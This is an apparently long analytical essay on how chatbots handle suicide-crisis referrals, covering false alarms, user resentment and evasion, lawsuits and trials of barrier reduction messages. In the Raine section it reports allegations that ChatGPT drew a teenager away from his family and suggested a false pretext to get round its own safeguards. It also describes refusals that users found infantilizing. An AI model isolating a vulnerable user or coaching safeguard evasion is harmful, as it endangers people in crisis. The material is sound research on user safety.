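The cautious detector makes 8,991 fewer false referrals than the original but misses 150 more messages from people in crisis, or about one for every 60 false referrals avoided. If false referrals do no harm, the company should keep the original detector. If they make people less likely to act on true referrals, the cautious detector could lead to more contact with crisis lines overall, but only if each true referral became at least 19% more likely to lead to contact (950 / 800 = 1.19). Nobody has measured whether fewer false alarms would have an effect that large.

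A detector that misses one message may still catch the person in a later one, since people in crisis usually write more than one. If it missed each message independently with a chance of 20%, it would miss all of someone's first three messages less than 1% of the time. But its mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a person who only hints at suicide in one message will probably only hint in the next, and the detector may miss every one.

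False alarms probably cluster too, going repeatedly to people who write dark fiction, joke about dying or talk about an attempt they made years ago. If the 9,990 false referrals were scattered at random among hundreds of thousands of users, few people would see more than one, and almost nobody would learn to distrust them. A previous attempt is a well-known sign of future risk, so some of the users who most need to believe a referral may have seen the most false ones.

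Limiting repeats might reduce the number of alerts more than better detection would. Kline-Simon and colleagues estimated that alerts for the riskiest 5% of visits would produce a median of 162 alerts a day across the health system. Counting only each patient's first visit cut the median to two a day. But a patient who seemed safe at the first visit and became suicidal later would never have triggered an alert. A chatbot that gave only one referral per person would also risk missing a later crisis.

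### False alarms in public warnings

In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told people to expect an electric shock and then called it off. When he repeated the threat, they showed weaker physical signs of fear than before. This is clear evidence that a single false alarm can weaken the response to the next warning, but Breznitz measured fear, and people who are less afraid might still take precautions.

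Tornado warnings give a better idea of what people do, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. However, people's impressions of how often local warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate. It is hard to see how residents could have learned from a rate they didn't know, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result.

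*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a later survey of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, found no such effect. Neither the actual false alarm rate in a person's county nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether they would take protective action. People who believed that false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would take shelter. Survey answers are weaker evidence than death counts, since people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. But the result suggests that false alarms don't always make people complacent.

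The results may be mixed partly because people forgive a false alarm when they can see why it happened. A tornado warning still looks sensible if the tornado passes five miles away. The clinicians in Boston were also willing to accept false positives when the danger was serious. A novelist who gets a crisis referral after asking about a character's death may find it just as understandable, while someone who gets one after mentioning that they are tired may find it harder to excuse.

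### Where the comparison with doctors breaks down

Overload is unlikely to be a major problem for chatbot users. The clinicians in Ancker's study saw a median of three reminders per visit, on dozens of subjects, while treating a patient. A chatbot user may see the same referral many times but seldom has to sort it from a dozen other urgent messages. The hospital finding that applies best to chatbots is the one about alerts that tell the reader nothing new.

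Doctors are also well placed to judge whether an alert is wrong, because they have medical training, the patient's history and often the patient in front of them. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about very severe drug interactions. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Doctors evidently dismiss most alerts for good reasons, even if a few of the exceptions are dangerous.

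Only the chatbot user knows for certain whether a message was fiction, a joke or a confession. But they may be a much worse judge of how much danger they are in, particularly if their situation is changing quickly or they have been drinking. Some users whom the peer-support service Koko flagged as being in crisis denied it, and we can't tell from a denial alone whether the user or the detector was wrong.

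Users also get misleading feedback. A doctor who wrongly dismisses a drug warning may later see the patient fall ill. But if a suicidal user dismisses a referral and the crisis passes, the referral will look unnecessary in hindsight, even though the danger was real. Users who died after dismissing one can't learn from the mistake. Survivors therefore come to believe that referrals are unnecessary more often than they are.

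A chatbot could avoid some repeated false alarms by asking whether it had misunderstood. If the user explained that they were writing a story, the chatbot could stop giving referrals about that story. It shouldn't treat the answer as permanent, though, because the same user may later describe their own situation.

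## Whether users resent referrals, rephrase around them or hide their distress

Users who have stopped noticing crisis referrals won't call the number, and neither will users who are sick of them. But users who are sick of referrals have read the message, and may argue with the chatbot, reword their next message to avoid another referral, switch chatbots, or stop mentioning suicide. It is more worrying when users reword messages or hide suicidal thoughts than when they overlook a referral, because a chatbot can try again with someone who skims past a phone number.

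### Resentment, tedium and inattention

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out his idea of reactance in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). When something threatens a freedom that people believe they have, they want to restore it, and the more the freedom matters to them, the stronger the urge. If the threat comes from a message, they may also turn against whoever sent it.

Nobody has to call 988, so it isn't obvious which freedom a crisis referral threatens. Users seem to care more about the freedom to talk about whatever they like with a chatbot they have come to rely on. A referral at the end of an otherwise attentive reply hardly limits that freedom, but one that replaces the reply takes it away for the moment, and repeating it after the user has said no adds to the pressure.

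In *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication*, Dillard and Shen (2005) showed people forceful or mild messages about flossing and drinking to study what reactance consists of. Anger and counterarguments were so closely linked that the researchers treated them as a single state. The man who told Tang and colleagues that advice to see a doctor was infantilizing showed both anger and a counterargument, pointing out that he had a computer and a telephone.

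A single referral can provoke reactance, but message fatigue, another kind of resistance, develops only after many. *Message Fatigue* (So, Kim and Cohen, 2017) defines it as exhaustion and boredom after long exposure to similar, redundant messages. In *How Message Fatigue toward Health Messages Leads to Ineffective Persuasive Outcomes*, Kim and So (2018) found that people who were more tired of anti-obesity messages reported both more reactance and more inattention. Chatbot users tired of repeated referrals could therefore get angry, stop paying attention, or do one and then the other.

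This research comes from public health campaigns, whose audiences were mostly not in crisis. If its distinctions carry over to chatbots, a company would need to know which problem it had before redesigning a referral:

| | Does it take repetition? | Does the user read the message? | Likely effect of a bolder design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Yes | Less each time | Restores some attention |
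| Message fatigue | Yes | At first, then perhaps not | Uncertain |
| Reactance | No, but repetition may add to it | Yes | More resentment |

### What users and clinicians told researchers

Tang and colleagues give the fullest account of how users react. In August 2025, they surveyed 53 people in the United States: 32 who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They asked about refusals, which they defined broadly as replies in which a chatbot fails to engage as the user expected. Many refusals end with a suggestion to seek help elsewhere. Only 13 of the 32 users had received a refusal while seeking support.

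The survey responses were milder than the interviews. Participants rated examples of refusals, drawn from news stories and Reddit, on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The professionals' average was 4.07, almost exactly neutral, and the users' was 3.64. If each person counts once, the standard error of that gap is about 0.5, so the two groups may not differ at all. Both groups together expected the long-term effect (4.07) to be better than the immediate one (3.49). These ratings are guesses about other people's experiences, but they are mild given that most of the examples came from people complaining online.

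In the interviews, the users were often angry or hurt. One man thought of ChatGPT as a friend and was furious when it wouldn't discuss something with him: "how dare you?" Another knew he was dealing with a machine and its safety protocols but still felt "kind of betrayed". A woman with a disability who talks to chatbots a lot said that suggestions to go for a walk ignored what disabled people can do and could make her distress worse.

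The same woman made the earlier remarks about boilerplate and police welfare checks. She also said that 988 had once checked her location, which felt like an invasion of privacy. She is the only interviewee quoted on how referrals and redirections look after long use, so the direct evidence that users come to recognize them rests largely on one person. She preferred blunt refusals because softened ones were hard to tell apart from the chatbot's usual replies and spoiled a voice she relied on. This is a slightly different objection from finding the messages tedious.

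The man who had been furious later decided that ChatGPT had been right, and wished he had listened sooner. A researcher who measured his reaction only on the day would have recorded the referral as a failure. He said that when the chatbot shuts him down, he now takes it as a sign that he is getting too worked up, and starts to feel better. He also felt lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center. The man who felt betrayed came to accept that the chatbot was trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help him.

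Most of the clinicians defended sending people to human help. One cited the principle of doing no harm. She said nobody knows how a distressed person will interpret a chatbot's reply, so she thought it best for the chatbot to defer to professionals at that moment. Another said a professional can observe a person and judge their mood, which she believed AI could not do. But one clinician said that a chatbot that only gave out a crisis number could seem to be "hanging up on them". The first clinician agreed that users might take a referral as a sign that the AI had given up on them, but said they could misread any other reply too.

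This is a good argument for making a referral but a weaker one for repeating it, because repeating the number doesn't make the chatbot's other replies any safer. The clinicians' experience also comes mainly from people who have reached professional care, whereas the users in the study often turned to chatbots because they distrusted such care or couldn't get it.

Six volunteers can show that a reaction exists but not how common it is, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. The volunteers described refusals involving medical advice, prayer and an online quarrel as well as crisis help.

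### Whether users learn to avoid the referral

Users can resent a referral without evading it. Repeated referrals cause evasion only if users work out what triggers them and successfully reword their messages to avoid them. A user who rewords a message and still gets the referral has become more frustrated but hasn't avoided detection.

There is a little evidence that users can work out what triggers a referral. The woman who preferred blunt refusals liked them because they showed her that something she had said was "tripping the system", though she didn't say that she then rephrased it. Her comment points to a problem with giving referrals a distinct style, which the research on habituation seemed to favor. If users can easily recognize a referral, they can also more easily learn what sets it off.

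Another interviewee switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her requests, and found it less deep than she wanted but still somewhat useful as a guide. The refusals she described concerned prayer and ritual, not crises. A user who switched to avoid crisis referrals would probably get another one, because nearly every chatbot that Nepal and colleagues tested gave a referral when a user first disclosed suicidal thoughts. However, the new chatbot would have no record of what the user had told the old one, including any signs that the danger had been rising.

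The best evidence that people change their wording comes from social media. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) used 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 to study content moderation in communities that promote eating disorders. Instagram had blocked searches for some of these communities' tags and put warnings on others. Users responded by altering the tags' spellings, which grew more elaborate over time. Posts under the altered tags drew more participation and support and contained more material about self-harm.

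The comparison with chatbots is loose in several ways. Instagram was hiding posts, so people had to change the tags to find each other, while a crisis referral by itself hides nothing. The changes also spread through a community whose members could copy one another, whereas most people talk to a chatbot alone, although they can trade advice on forums. Blocking tags is also crude, and a modern language model can often understand an unusual spelling from its context. The study shows that people at risk will adapt to a system that obstructs them, but not that they will take the trouble to avoid a phone number they could ignore.

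Someone who wants a chatbot to listen might hide their intentions to avoid a referral that would end the conversation. Someone who wants dangerous information might also hide their intentions, but to get round the chatbot's refusal to provide it, and they would have that reason even if the chatbot had never mentioned a crisis line.

### The Raine case

The best-known case of alleged evasion is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In November, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). Silberling's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* (2025) reports that OpenAI's count covers roughly nine months of use, or about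 one referral every two or three days.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its filing, the company says he told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It contends that he bypassed its safeguards by giving a false purpose for his questions. OpenAI also says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's original complaint quoted selected portions of his chats that needed more context.

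In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents blame the product, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his most harmful thoughts and drew him away from the people close to him. They attribute this to changes in OpenAI's instructions to the model. According to the complaint, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI instructed it to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and never to quit the conversation, and in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the chatbot had suggested the false purpose to him. If so, he didn't have to learn this tactic from repeated referrals.

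The two sides' figures are easier to reconcile than their conclusions, because ChatGPT could easily have referred him more than 100 times and still failed to refer him on most of the occasions that called for it. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't, and that OpenAI's systems had identified 377 messages as about self-harm. If ChatGPT made about 100 referrals, each in response to a different one of those messages, nearly three-quarters of the messages would have received none.

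Fortune also reports that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. The six-to-one ratio is hard to interpret without the transcripts, partly because any referral that named the "988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline" in full would add to ChatGPT's count.

Even if OpenAI is right that he evaded its safeguards, the case can't show that repeated referrals were the reason. By the company's account, stating a false purpose got him information that ChatGPT would otherwise have withheld. That gave him a motive to get around refusals, but it doesn't show that he was trying to avoid crisis referrals. The published accounts don't establish whether he stated false purposes after repeated referrals, which is the minimum evidence needed to link the two.

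Several other things were changing at the same time. According to the complaint, his chats rose from a few dozen a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The rise followed OpenAI's February change to ChatGPT's instructions. He was apparently in growing danger, and his conversations may also have been getting longer, which OpenAI has acknowledged can weaken ChatGPT's safeguards. If later referrals had less effect than earlier ones, any of these changes could explain it.

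The rest of the conversation may also have weakened the referrals. In one exchange quoted in the complaint, Raine said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. The chatbot replied that his brother knew only the side he chose to show, while it had seen everything and was still his friend. A suggestion to confide in a trusted person is unlikely to persuade someone who is also getting messages like that. If such replies were typical, they may have made even the first referral fail, as well as the later ones.

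We also know about this case because he died. A teenager who saw a hundred referrals and eventually called a crisis line, or who got better on their own, would be very unlikely to appear in a lawsuit. So we can't use cases chosen for their terrible outcomes to estimate how often repeated referrals fail, or to judge whether fewer would have worked better.

No trial has tested either side's account. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the Raine suit coordinated with other suits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts the total at 13, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gives 12. By December 1, there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Searches found no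 ruling on the Raine family's claims and no trial date. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to strict liability for defects, or a service, as the company maintains. The court could settle that without deciding anything about repeated referrals. A trial might, however, make more of the transcripts public, since the family has chosen to keep only some of them under seal.

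### Hiding suicidal thoughts altogether

People also hide suicidal thoughts from professionals, often because they fear what will happen next. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *It Is Never Okay to Talk About Suicide*, asked 66 therapy clients why they had concealed such thoughts from their therapist. About 70% cited practical consequences, mainly involuntary hospitalization. Some expected to be hospitalized even if they disclosed only mild thoughts.

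A clinician interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that when she has to escalate a case of suicidal intent, clients often feel that she has broken their trust and may decide to tell her nothing more in case she calls the police again. She can hope to repair the relationship over later sessions, but she doubted that an AI could do the same.

A scripted referral has no such consequence because it only names a service, so a user who understands this has much less reason to hide their distress. People may even tell chatbots more than they tell other people. The man who felt infantilized also said it was easier to be honest with a chatbot because he didn't have to think about how anyone would judge him. But when he mentioned alcohol and aging and a chatbot told him to see a doctor, he felt that it was no longer on his side and wondered what would happen to the information he had given. A referral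 can therefore make someone feel watched even if it triggers no further action. The message could ease some of that fear by explaining who will see the conversation and what a crisis line does with a caller's location.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025, told a chatbot thoughts she hid from people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that her family later learned of nearly 1,800 pages of conversation between her and a ChatGPT therapist called Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist hadn't known how bad things were. ChatGPT recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it.

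Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. Confiding in Harry may have made it easier to go on telling nobody else, but her daughter might have kept silent with other people anyway. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that many people feel they can't turn to each other because they would be a burden, and that feeling doesn't depend on chatbots. The family chose not to sue, so no court will examine the question.

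In the published account, being referred to 988 didn't stop her from confiding in ChatGPT, so her case is poor evidence that referrals make people stop talking about their distress. It fits better with the objection that naming a service isn't enough. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, said that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

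But users might disclose less to a chatbot that could alert someone. One of the newer lawsuits alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor contacted emergency services when a 15-year-old wrote about suicide, according to The San Francisco Focal. Contacting emergency services could save a person whose danger the chatbot had recognized, but therapy clients hide their thoughts to avoid that kind of consequence. If users learned that certain statements would bring the police, some of them would presumably stop making those statements, and the chatbot would have more trouble recognizing when they were in danger. Nobody seems to know how many would do so, or whether alerts would save more lives than would be lost because users stayed silent.

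### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Companion chatbots also have to repeat another standard message. New York requires them to tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. California requires a similar reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. In a 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that such reminders may be ineffective or even harmful.

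UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes an argument against laws that require such reminders. Multiple studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know that a chatbot can't feel and become attached anyway, contrary to the laws' premise that reminding them will make them less attached. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or turn others against them. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder might make them more attached.

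The researchers also argue that a reminder that their only source of support isn't a person could make someone who already feels isolated feel even more alone. In the most extreme case, they warn, a user might think of dying as a way to join the chatbot. They mention a young person who expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

The man who felt betrayed by what he knew was a machine is a small example of the researchers' first point, but their conclusion is harder to establish. Studies of whether users know that a chatbot isn't human don't show how a notice saying so affects them in the middle of a painful conversation. The notice might hurt them more than the researchers fear, or they might not read it. One final message can't show that a reminder gave a person the idea of joining a chatbot, and that person might have needed a clearer reminder that the chatbot wasn't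 someone they could join.

The argument also covers only people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". It has little bearing on a user who has begun to believe that the chatbot is conscious or loves them, or on a child who was never sure either way. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and call for research on when to send or pause them.

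Some users want more disclosure. The woman who objected to boilerplate told Tang and colleagues that chatbots should explain what they can and can't do, even if they have to make people sit through a short explanation. The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend said he considered supporting information "another word for care". Clinicians agreed that users should learn a chatbot's limits before it refuses to help. A clear explanation at the start would meet these requests without interrupting anyone in distress, though users might forget it over months of use.

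Even if these reminders cause harm, crisis referrals might not. A reminder tells a lonely user that the chatbot isn't a person, while a referral offers a person to talk to. But a chatbot can easily combine the two, for example by introducing 988 with an explanation that it is only an AI and can't help. A user who has just confided in it may remember the rejection better than the number. Where the law doesn't require both at once, the chatbot could give the number and save the reminder for a calmer moment.

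## Referrals tailored to the user's reason for not seeking help

A person who won't contact a crisis line because they expect the police to come learns nothing from seeing its number again. A barrier reduction intervention involves asking for the reason and responding to it. Nepal and colleagues point out that gatekeeper training teaches the same approach. It trains non-professionals to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and connect them with it. Persuasion usually involves finding out what is stopping the person and helping to solve it. The chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' audit hardly ever tried this.

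### How the exchange works

Details differ between versions, but a full exchange has five steps:

1. The system shows the crisis resources, as any referral would.
2. It asks how likely the person is to use them. Anyone who says "very likely" can go straight to the resources.
3. It asks everyone else what is holding them back, usually with a short menu of common reasons.
4. It answers the chosen reason in a few sentences.
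5. It offers the link or number again.

In a hypothetical example, a user who chose "I don't want the police called" might read that many people worry about this, that crisis lines rarely send emergency services, and that the user can text instead of calling. The number to text would appear below the answer.

The menu has to match the reasons people have. Jaroszewski and colleagues built theirs by asking thousands of users of Koko, a peer-support app, why they had avoided the crisis services the app had shown them, then sorting a random sample of 245 replies. One of the most common reasons, at 13%, was that the person wasn't in danger and could cope alone. The researchers left this reason off the menu because they couldn't tell which users were mistaken about it, and they worried that contradicting someone would seem dismissive. They chose misconceptions that two or three factual sentences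 could correct.

### More reported use on Koko

Koko's users post anonymously about stressful situations and reply to one another. In August and September 2017, the app randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions. Classifiers flagged posts by 1,580 of these users as signs of a possible crisis, with human moderators reviewing the uncertain cases. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and their problem. The 805 in the control group then carried on using the app. The app asked the other 775 how likely they were to use the services and, unless they said "very likely", showed them a menu of five barriers with an answer to each.

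Koko sent a follow-up survey five hours later, and 652 people (41.3%) answered. Among them, 48.9% of those offered the barrier reduction intervention said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group. That is one extra person using a service for every 11 offered the intervention. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as not having used a service, the figures are 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23. People who didn't answer were slightly more likely to be at high risk, though this could be due to chance.

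Both groups saw the referral, so this gap measures the effect of adding the questions and answers, not *e*(1), the effect of a first referral.

Most users were reluctant at the start. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the services, and 69.0% of these later reported doing so. But so did 43.3% of the people who had said they weren't likely to, so "not likely" was far from a firm refusal. Nobody asked the control group this question, which makes it hard to see how much the intervention changed the minds of reluctant users. We can make a rough estimate by supposing that 21.8% of the control group would also have said "very likely" and that 69.0% of those used a service:

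> reluctant controls using a service = (39.8% − 0.218 × 69.0%) / 0.782 ≈ 32%

On that assumption, the intervention raised use among reluctant people from about 32% to 43%. The researchers say that asking the question may itself have made willing users more likely to follow through, in which case the estimate is too high.

The reluctant users could choose more than one barrier:

| Barrier | Share choosing it |
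|---|---|
| "I just want to chat" | 53.1% |
| Don't want the police called | 42.5% |
| Thoughts too intense | 30.7% |
| Don't trust professionals | 19.7% |
| Don't have a phone | 13.7% |

The paper reports that 78.2% of the reluctant users opened at least one of the answers. This may be a mistake, because 78.2% is also the share of users who were reluctant.

When Koko first flagged them, 545 of the 1,580 users denied being in crisis. About half said the system had misread them, and the rest said they had been writing about someone else. The researchers kept both groups in the trial because they thought someone afraid of the police might well deny being in danger. At follow-up, 40.7% of those who had said they were misread reported using a crisis service, as did 47.8% of those who had said they were writing about someone else. These rates are close to the average for the whole trial, and the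 researchers concluded that some of the denials were probably untrue. Some people may also have contacted a service on a friend's behalf, but a chatbot still shouldn't treat a denial as conclusive.

The weakest part of the trial is how it measured service use. The survey asked whether people had tried any of the resources, and someone who only opened a website might have said yes. Nearly 40% of the control group said they had tried one, which seems too high given the hotline ad's call rate of under 1%, even though Koko's users had come looking for support. The researchers don't know which resource was tried by more than 40% of the people who said yes. Among the known answers, a text line was the most common, reported by 18.5% of the intervention group and 14.4% of the control group, compared with 5.2% and 4.6% for suicide hotlines. One of the three researchers also co-founded Koko, a for-profit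 company.

### No more clicks at a Dutch helpline

Van der Burgt and colleagues (2024) tried to build on the Koko result in the Dutch trial mentioned earlier, in which about a third of participants followed a link to a helpline. They describe the trial in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*. They worked with 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline, which has an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 3,800 people take the test each month. About 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

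In late 2022, the team randomly assigned 1,222 test-takers who had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Both groups first had to choose a reason they might not want to talk to a counselor. The control group then read general advice. The intervention group read a message written for their chosen reason, with a quotation from someone who had sought help, two from counselors, and a note that the helpline gets an average of 450 requests a day. At the end, everyone chose between buttons marked "exit" and "helpline".

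Of the people who finished, 33.1% of the intervention group and 35.7% of the control group chose the helpline, a difference that chance could easily explain. The confidence interval runs from a decrease of about nine percentage points to an increase of about four, so an immediate benefit as large as Koko's nine points looks unlikely here.

The tailored message made people say they were more likely to contact the helpline later. On a five-point scale, the average rose from 2.41 to 2.78 in the intervention group and from 2.40 to 2.55 in the control group. Van der Burgt's team found this encouraging, but the helpline is anonymous, so they couldn't check whether anyone followed through. In their data, people who started the trial one point higher on the scale had 23% higher odds of clicking the link. If a one-point gain from the message raised the odds equally, the extra 0.22 points that the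 team attribute to it would raise the share who clicked by only about one percentage point. Nepal and colleagues note that other attempts to promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behavior.

In the intervention group, 39.5% of participants left before the end, compared with 34.2% of the control group. That difference is borderline statistically significant. The tailored version had more to read, which may have led some people to leave.

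### Why the two trials may disagree

| | Koko | Dutch helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | App users whose posts suggested a crisis | Website visitors with severe suicidal thoughts |
| People very likely to make contact | Included | Excluded |
| Control group | Saw the referral only | Gave their barrier, then read general advice |
| Outcome | Said they had tried a resource, typically about 11 hours later | Clicked a link straight away |
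| Intervention versus control | 48.9% versus 39.8% | 33.1% versus 35.7% |

The most important difference between the studies seems to be their control groups. Koko compared the whole procedure with a referral alone. Van der Burgt's team asked everyone the same question, then compared a tailored answer with a general one. Both results make sense if most of the benefit comes from being asked.

Having to put a reason into words may have led some participants to reconsider it, and each trial offers some support for this. On Koko, neither which barriers people explored nor how many predicted whether they used a service, as one might expect if the tailored answers contributed little. In the Netherlands, about a third of the people who finished clicked through to the helpline, although fewer than 10% of test-takers usually visit the contact page. The share is 22% even if everyone who quit early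 is counted as not clicking, and the trial had excluded the people keenest to make contact.

Neither piece of evidence is strong. The Koko analysis had too few people in each subgroup to detect a modest difference between barriers. The Dutch participants had volunteered for a study, and the last screen offered the helpline as one of only two choices, which could have raised the click rate by itself. A trial with three groups would give stronger evidence. One group would get only the referral, the second would also be asked about their barrier, and the third would be asked and then get a response to the barrier they named.

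Timing could also explain the disagreement. Someone who reads at midnight that the police rarely get involved may not want to talk then, but may send a text the next morning. Koko's survey would have recorded that text, but the Dutch button would not have. The barriers also differed. The most common one in the Dutch trial was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", which is close to a belief the Koko team had left out because facts couldn't easily correct it. The Dutch menu didn't include fear of the police.

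I think the control groups are probably the main explanation, but Koko's result could also have been partly luck. The confidence interval for its relative increase runs from 3% to 46%, and nobody has reproduced the result. ResourceBot, which included a barrier reduction intervention, did not have similar success.

### Other attempts to overcome reluctance

Harvard's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)*, a direct follow-up to the Koko trial, was to test the same procedure on RallyPoint, a social network for American servicemembers and veterans. It ended early with 29 participants, far too few to detect an effect like Koko's. According to the trial's rationale, soldiers who died by suicide had been more likely than comparable soldiers to believe that getting mental health care would hurt their careers or make them look weak. That concern would have been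 hard to answer, because an app can't promise a soldier that getting care won't have those effects.

The eBridge program for college students had an encouraging early result that later disappeared. It offered students at risk of suicide personalized feedback and an online exchange with a counselor trained in motivational interviewing, which draws out a person's own reasons for changing instead of pressing them to change. The pilot, *Online suicide risk screening and intervention with college students* (2015), included 76 students. Two months later, those offered eBridge felt more ready to seek help and were more likely to have started treatment than those who got only the feedback.

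King, Eisenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Electronic Bridge to Mental Health for College Students*, then repeated the test with 3,363 students at four universities. After six months, 31.1% of the eBridge group and 31.9% of the control group had received treatment. The eBridge group was also no readier to seek help. Only about a fifth of the students offered a counselor wrote to one. Those who did were more likely to get treatment, but they had also been more willing to seek professional help before the study began, so the counselor may not have been the reason.

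The eBridge trial measured whether people started therapy or medication, which is harder than texting a crisis line, so it doesn't refute the Koko result. But it does suggest caution about a single positive trial in which most participants never answered the follow-up. *Effect of a Motivational Interviewing–Based Intervention on Initiation of Mental Health Treatment* reports another trial of motivational interviewing, with 159 adolescents who had screened positive for suicide risk in emergency departments. That intervention also failed to get more of them into treatment within two months.

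At one university, some students who wrote to an eBridge counselor asked whether they were talking to "a bot". King and colleagues suspected that these students wanted a real person. A chatbot can't meet that wish, although many of its users may have chosen it because it isn't a person.

Crisis Line Facilitation goes further than any of these. In a single session, a therapist talks with someone who has recently been suicidal about the earlier crisis, what the line does, and what might stop the person from using it. They then call the line together for practice. The VA Office of Research and Development's *Facilitating Use of the Veterans Crisis Line in High-Risk Patients* describes a trial with 301 veterans in psychiatric hospitals who hadn't used the line for a year. Bornheimer, Lapidos and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing an Intervention to Increase Engagement*, credit the session with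 making people more comfortable about calling and with fewer reported suicide attempts afterward, but not with more calls, which was the trial's main outcome. If people attempted suicide less often without calling more, the session must have helped in some other way, perhaps by getting them to plan for the next crisis.

That possibility matters for chatbots because a company that counted only crisis-line contacts would miss it. Cohen and colleagues tested a single-session intervention embedded in social media, and they likewise asked which ways of offering resources best support hope as well as help-seeking.

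### Which reasons a chatbot could answer

No published trial appears to have tested a barrier reduction intervention inside a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. KokoBot, which ran the exchange on Koko, mostly offered buttons and prewritten replies. A modern chatbot could let people give a reason in their own words and respond to reasons that a preset list would not include.

Some people don't seek help because they fear being a burden. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, draws on earlier experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated the inconvenience. If chatbot users make the same mistake, a chatbot could tell them about it. The study also suggests that a chatbot might help users rehearse what they would say to another person. This is an idea rather than a finding,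 and the study raises the concern that quick relief from a chatbot could leave users just as reluctant to approach people.

"I just want to chat" is probably an even more common reason among chatbot users, who are already chatting, than among Koko users. A text or online chat service is closer to what these users want than a phone number, and Koko's figures suggest that people may accept an alternative to calling if offered one. The chatbot could mention that service first and offer to keep talking while the user tries it.

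Fear of the police is harder to address. Koko told worried users that crisis lines send emergency services in less than 1% of cases. An answer like this has to be accurate where the user lives and remain accurate over time, so a company would do better to have experts write and update it than to let the model improvise. It should also say "rarely", not "never". The woman who told Tang and colleagues about 988 checking her location would have recognized a blanket assurance as false, and a user who was reassured and then found an officer at the door would have good reason to distrust every later referral.

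Some people fear seeking help because of past experience. Bornheimer and colleagues interviewed three patients with schizoaffective disorder and seven staff members at a community mental health service. One interviewee said that many patients remember being restrained in hospital and avoid asking for help because the police might come. Telling such a patient that their fear is a misconception would be wrong and insulting. The team plans to train staff to suggest ways of keeping a call more private, such as using a pseudonym, and to make clear that the decision to call is the patient's. A chatbot could do the same, and this approach would also be less likely to provoke reactance.

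Other barriers are practical. The interviewees pointed out that many homeless patients have no phone. A chatbot user has some kind of device, but it may be a school laptop or a shared computer. That person needs a service they can reach from a browser rather than persuasion to seek help.

Even a user with no particular objection may not understand what the referral offers. One interviewee said there were signs for 988 everywhere but wondered whether people knew "what happens when you call". A chatbot could explain in three sentences who answers and what they are likely to ask. This would give the user new information, which repeating the number does not.

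### Whether a tailored message would wear out too

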